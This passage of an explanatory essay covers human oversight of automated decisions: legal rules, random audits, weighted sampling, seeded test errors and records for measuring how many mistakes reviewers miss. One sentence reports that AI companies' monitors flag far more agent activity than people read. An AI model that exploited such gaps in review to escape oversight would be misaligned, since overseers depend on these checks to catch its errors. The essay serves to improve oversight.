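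Green would move the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises the proposal as requiring the institution to justify and evaluate the system, with democratic review and approval. A housing office, for example, would have to show in advance that using the system was appropriate and that its caseworkers could catch the errors it was likely to make. If they couldn't, the office shouldn't buy the system and rely on them to catch those errors.

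The evidence supports part of this argument. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people missed most errors that required knowledge of the rules to spot, but caught most simpler ones. People can provide useful oversight when the task and the screen suit it. Green's objection still applies wherever the law accepts a human reviewer as a safeguard without requiring a check that the reviewer's task is suitable.

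### The reply, and how well it holds up

A defender of these rules could answer that they are useful even if reviewers miss many errors, because they make someone responsible, create a record and give people a way to appeal.

In the Uber case, Article 22 gave the drivers' complaint a legal basis, and the company was fined, not an employee who had failed to override the software. The AI Act will go further by dividing duties between the developer and the organisation that uses the system.

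The reply is weaker on records. The AI Act requires organisations to keep a system's automatic logs, which may show that a caseworker clicked "confirm" but not whether she read the file. If the office deletes the logs after the minimum six months, a claimant who challenges a refusal in the ninth month will find no logs. In its draft, the ICO asks organisations to record how the person was involved. This is better, but the record may still not show that the person relied too heavily on the system without saying so.

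Under the EU, UK and Californian rules on automated decisions, people have extra rights, including appeal, only if human involvement in the decision is not meaningful. A benefits office that convinces a court that its review is meaningful no longer has to offer those rights, although the claimant may be able to appeal under ordinary benefits law. If the review is poor, the claimant loses a safeguard and gets little in return.

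This also gives organisations a reason not to test their reviewers. Suppose an office finds that its caseworkers catch only 30% of wrong recommendations. A claimant could use that figure to argue that the review isn't meaningful. An office that never measured its catch rate could offer hundreds of files marked "reviewed" as evidence of review. Green's concern about false legitimacy applies most strongly here, because the law can put the office that tested its reviewers in a worse position than the one that didn't.

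The AI Act mostly avoids this problem. Its oversight duties apply even if a person makes the final decision, so an organisation can't escape them by adding a reviewer. However, the duties don't start until December 2027, and many older systems will be exempt.

The two positions can be combined. Lawmakers could keep the requirement for a reviewer, along with the responsibility and appeal rights it creates, and also require organisations to publish evidence that their reviewers catch errors. The EU may not need a new law to do this. The technical standards that delayed the AI Act could specify how developers should test whether people can oversee a system "effectively", including how many of its errors reviewers catch.

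## How can errors that nobody flags be found?

An office has to find the errors its reviewers missed before it can publish evidence that they catch errors. Its ordinary records don't list the missed errors, so it has to check decisions that look fine, or plant errors and count how many its reviewers find.

### How many errors remain

Suppose a system handles 10,000 claims (all the figures in this example are invented). It decides 8,000 automatically and gets 2% of them wrong. It refers the other 2,000 with a recommendation, and 500 of the recommendations are wrong. Caseworkers mistakenly overturn 2% of the 1,500 right ones. The number of errors that remain depends on their catch rate:

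| | Catch rate of 40% | Catch rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong automatic decisions | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong recommendations that caseworkers confirm | 300 | 150 |
| Right recommendations that caseworkers overturn | 30 | 30 |
| Total errors | 490 | 340 |
| Override rate | 11.5% | 19% |

Without review there would be 660 errors. The first team reduces that number by about a quarter and the second by nearly half. Of the 490 errors left after the first team's review, only the 30 mistaken reversals leave a visible disagreement.

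The better team has the higher override rate here, but as in the first example office, that rate alone isn't enough to judge a team's quality. A team that catches 40% of wrong recommendations and overturns 12% of right ones also has an override rate of 19%, and it leaves 640 errors.

### Auditing a random sample

To estimate the error rate of automatic decisions, the office can pick some at random and have an expert decide each claim from scratch. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. An office that audits 300 decisions and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 80 errors among 8,000 decisions.

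In the example, 2% of automatic decisions are wrong, so an audit of 300 would find six errors on average. If it found exactly six, the 95% range for the error rate would be about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 70 to 340 errors among the 8,000.

The office can audit confirmed recommendations in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. The weaker team in the table confirmed 1,770 recommendations, of which 300 were wrong, so an audit of 300 confirmations would find about 51 errors. The same audit of the better team would find about 28. Auditing confirmations is the most direct way to measure silent over-reliance because it counts the office's real errors.

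The auditor shouldn't see the original outcome, since it may sway her just as a recommendation sways a caseworker. If she accepted half the wrong decisions, she would find three errors in 300 instead of six, and the office would conclude that its error rate was 1% instead of 2%.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a form of this blinding for people who request an advance on their first payment of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. A model scores the requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to staff. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department mixes these requests with a randomly selected control group. Staff don't see a risk score, and nobody tells them that the model made the referral. So they can't treat a referral as evidence of fraud, but they also don't learn what made a request look risky.

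DWP reports that in 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. That comparison relies on staff decisions, so it doesn't show how often staff were right. A control group can also reveal fraud among requests the model rates as low risk, which an office would never find by checking only those rated high risk.

### Finding rare errors with fewer checks

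If errors are rare, most audited files will be correct, but an office can find more errors by sampling more heavily where it expects them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Riskier content is more likely to be selected, but every item has some chance, and the company adjusts the results for these differences.

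Suppose 140 of the 160 wrong automatic decisions are among 1,000 claims with gaps in their wage records. The office audits 200 of those claims and 100 of the other 7,000. It can expect to find about 28 errors, compared with six in a simple random sample of 300 claims. To estimate the total number of errors, it counts each one found in the first group as five, because it audited one claim in five, and each one found in the second group as 70. This estimate is right on average, and its margin of error is about 30% smaller than the simple sample's.

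The office has to keep auditing the second group, even though it will usually find nothing there. Otherwise it would miss kinds of errors it hadn't expected, including those the system made with high confidence.

Auditors make mistakes too, and false alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose an auditor recognises 90% of wrong decisions but also faults 1% of right ones. If 2% of decisions are wrong, she will report an error rate of 2.8%, and more than a third of the errors she reports won't be errors. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

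true error rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of wrong decisions that the auditor recognises, and f is the share of right decisions that she reports as errors. In this case the formula gives (2.8% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 2%. An office that doesn't know r and f can at least have a second expert check every reported error.

### Refused applicants

An auditor can work out whether a housing claimant was entitled to support, because the answer depends on facts such as her income. Checking a loan refusal is harder, because the lender refused on a prediction that the applicant wouldn't repay, and without a loan there is no repayment record to check that prediction against.

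Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans, school admissions, hiring, and bail as examples. A court can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases him. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that exist but are hidden and outcomes that never occur. An office can uncover a refused claimant's true income with enough investigation, but nobody can observe whether someone would have repaid a loan she didn't get.

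A lender's records can therefore look good however many people it wrongly refuses. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of the 700 default. Its recorded default rate is 5% whether 20 or 200 of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit models only on approved applicants misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

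A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would narrowly refuse, and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, and borrowers who default may be worse off than if it had refused them. The same experiment with bail decisions could endanger other people. Where an experiment is unacceptable, an auditor can still check whether the data were right and the decision followed the rules, but not whether the prediction was right.

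### Planting cases with known errors

A seeded case is a test case with a known error. The office places seeded cases in a reviewer's queue to measure what share of the errors the reviewer catches. Because the office already knows the right answers, the result doesn't depend on an auditor spotting the errors.

Airports have long used this method. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. If the screener reports it, the software immediately displays a message that it was a test, and she checks the bag again without the added picture. The tests also give screeners practice, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

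Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted pictures had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

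However, screeners found 79% of the real items on average, a smaller share than of the inserted ones. Seeded cases are therefore better for comparing teams, or tracking one team over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through.

The researchers also calculated how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. With about 100 tests each, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 80% if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took 214 tests per person on average. An office with three caseworkers and 200 referrals a month could seed about six cases a month at the airport's rate, so giving each caseworker 100 tests would take more than four years. The office should therefore measure the team and not rank individuals.

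Even for a team, a catch rate based on a small number of planted errors is very uncertain. If caseworkers catch 20 of 50, their catch rate is 40%, but the 95% range is about 28% to 54%. In the example with 10,000 claims, that means 420 to 550 errors remain. If they catch 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. Fifty tests are still enough to distinguish a 40% catch rate from a 70% one, whose range would be 56% to 81%.

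### Fake cheating alerts

Duolingo has used seeded cases to test people who review an AI's output. In its online English exam, an AI raises an alert when it detects "copy-typing", which means typing out text from another source. A human proctor watches a recording of the exam and accepts or rejects the alert. For *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) attached fake alerts to 170 recordings with no sign of cheating and added these recordings to the proctors' normal work without telling the proctors.

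Proctors rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. Duolingo then changed its guidelines to tell proctors not to accept an alert unless the video showed suspicious behaviour. In a second round with 170 different recordings, they rejected 71%. The rounds were months apart, so other changes may have contributed to the increase.

The average hid large differences between groups of test takers. In the first round, proctors rejected 68% of fake alerts about test takers from the United States, Canada and France, 40% of those about Indian test takers and 18% of those about Chinese test takers. In the second round, the figures were 87%, 58% and 71%. Each group had only 15 to 30 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an office that reported only its overall catch rate could miss similar differences.

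Proctors also rejected 13% of the genuine alerts after the change, up from 9%. Belzak and colleagues couldn't tell whether the proctors were dismissing more false alarms or more real cheating, because nobody knew the right answer for any alerts except the fake ones.

### Unrealistic tests and deceiving staff

A planted error may be easier to spot than a real one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied two ways this can happen. In about one in six airport test images, the added object was at an odd angle to everything around it. This made it easier to notice, but they estimated that it raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. The choice of bags mattered much more. Detection fell by about 10 points when they left out images of uncluttered bags, and a real attacker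 would probably choose a cluttered one.

An office could make the same mistake by planting mainly swapped digits, because they are easy to create. In the experiment with greenhouse gas tables, people caught 82% of such errors but only 31% of those that required knowledge of the rules to spot. If half the planted errors were of each kind, the measured catch rate would be about 57%. If four in five of the office's real errors were of the second kind, the true catch rate would be about 41%. The office can use the random audit to learn which kinds of error the system makes, then plant a similar mix.

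*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes testing AI systems' scientific judgement by starting with a verified answer and introducing one known change. An office can test its caseworkers the same way, using a copy of a closed claim that two experts have checked. It should also plant some correct recommendations to find out how often caseworkers overturn them. The paper also compares neutral instructions with explicit instructions to look for errors. If caseworkers catch far more errors when told to look, they probably know enough but aren't checking closely. Otherwise, they may need training or better evidence on the screen.

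The tests involve deceiving staff. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, suggests that organisations consider "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. Staff who discover secret tests may feel spied on, or start looking for fake cases instead of reading files. The office can reduce the deception by telling staff that it plants cases, but not which ones. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about their tests.

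A test shouldn't harm anyone outside the office. Duolingo used exams whose results it had already certified, so a proctor who accepted a fake alert couldn't harm the test taker. In a benefits office, the software must stop any decision on a seeded claim before a letter or payment goes out. A caseworker who does her job well may also phone the claimant or the employer. Unless a colleague plays the person she calls, seeded cases can test only how well she checks the file.

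In the example with 10,000 claims, the ordinary reviews of the 2,000 referred claims would cost £100,000 at £50 per review. Auditing 300 automatic decisions and 300 confirmed recommendations and planting 50 errors would add 650 reviews, which would cost another £32,500.

### When a system learns only from visible errors

An organisation that doesn't look for hidden errors may also make its system worse while trying to improve it. Suppose a fraud check produces 100 false alarms and misses 100 frauds. Staff review every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they see all 100 false alarms and about five of the missed frauds. A software change then halves the false alarms but adds 200 missed frauds. Staff now see 50 false alarms and about 15 missed frauds, so the number of errors they see has fallen from about 105 to 65, even though the total has risen from 200 to 350.

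Akhtyamov tested this in the credit simulation described earlier, which also measured silent decisions. The system had to flag or clear customers under a compliance rule. Partway through, the rule changed, and the system began to flag too many people. An automated process then proposed fixes. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but audited only 5% of cleared ones.

In one version, the process adopted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. It made 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of 90 runs, the final system missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of ten runs, it missed 80% on average, yet its false-alarm rate was as low as that of a correctly updated system, largely because it had stopped flagging people.

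In the other version, a change also had to pass a test on past cases with known answers, both flagged and cleared. The process adopted 144 changes, none of them harmful, and no run missed more than 10%. One proposal was to stop treating an official designation as a reason to flag someone. It would have removed 287 false alarms but made 864 previously correct decisions wrong, so it failed the test.

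The answers had to reflect the new rule. When Akhtyamov used answers based on the old rule, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were the exact solution. The test was also sometimes too strict, blocking the right change in half the runs in the hardest setting.

This experiment used no language model. A fixed rule with some random errors made the decisions, and a program picked the proposed changes at random from a list. The 5% audit rate was an assumption. The experiment therefore shows how one-sided feedback can mislead an automated process, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at real lenders.

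The office could correct the imbalance by counting each missed fraud found in a 5% audit as 20. In the fraud example, the estimated total would rise from 200 to 350 after the change, so the office would know to reject the change. The estimate would be rough with so few audited errors, and Akhtyamov didn't test this remedy.

Reviewers at AI companies also see a one-sided sample. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity each week, and people read about 50 of them.

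### Which records to keep

Audits and seeded cases take time, so an office also needs records that it can collect on every claim. Each has a blind spot:

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | A caseworker confirmed a long file within seconds | Whether she thought about the claim during a longer review |
| Evidence opened | She never opened the document that settles the claim | Whether she understood what she opened |
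| Changes by reason | Which kinds of error caseworkers report | Errors they don't notice, or whether their changes were right |
| Appeals upheld | Some of the wrong refusals | Wrong approvals, and wrong refusals that nobody appeals |

Recording which evidence a caseworker opened is more useful than recording how long the review took, but it doesn't prove that the caseworker would have spotted an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that wrote software with planted defects. One billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the problem, but testing it with a cancelled charge wouldn't. Some participants produced evidence that could have revealed a defect but still missed the defect.

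The ICO's toolkit recommends logging when reviewers challenge or override a decision and what they considered. If caseworkers correct 40 income figures in March and none in April, the office may have fixed the fault, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. Adding a few test claims with deliberately wrong incomes would help the office find out which.

The number of successful appeals depends on how many people appeal and how many decisions are wrong. If an office wrongly refuses 100 people and 10 appeal successfully, a clearer refusal letter might raise the number of successful appeals to 30, even if decisions were just as accurate as before. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between user reports and the measured amount of harmful content.

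The office should also record when someone finds each error. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this for AI-generated research work, with separate categories for defects found during review, after review, and once the work is in use. If the office finds most wrong income figures only after payments start, its review is failing to catch that kind of error. The record will still leave out errors that nobody ever finds.

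One good result isn't enough, because people's behaviour changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits. The office can use the records to notice such a change between audits.

But the records become less informative if managers turn them into targets. A caseworker who must spend five minutes on each claim can leave the file open while she does something else. The office would do better to use the records to choose which files to audit. For example, it could check one in five of the claims that caseworkers confirmed in under a minute and one in fifty of the rest, then weight the results as Pinterest does.
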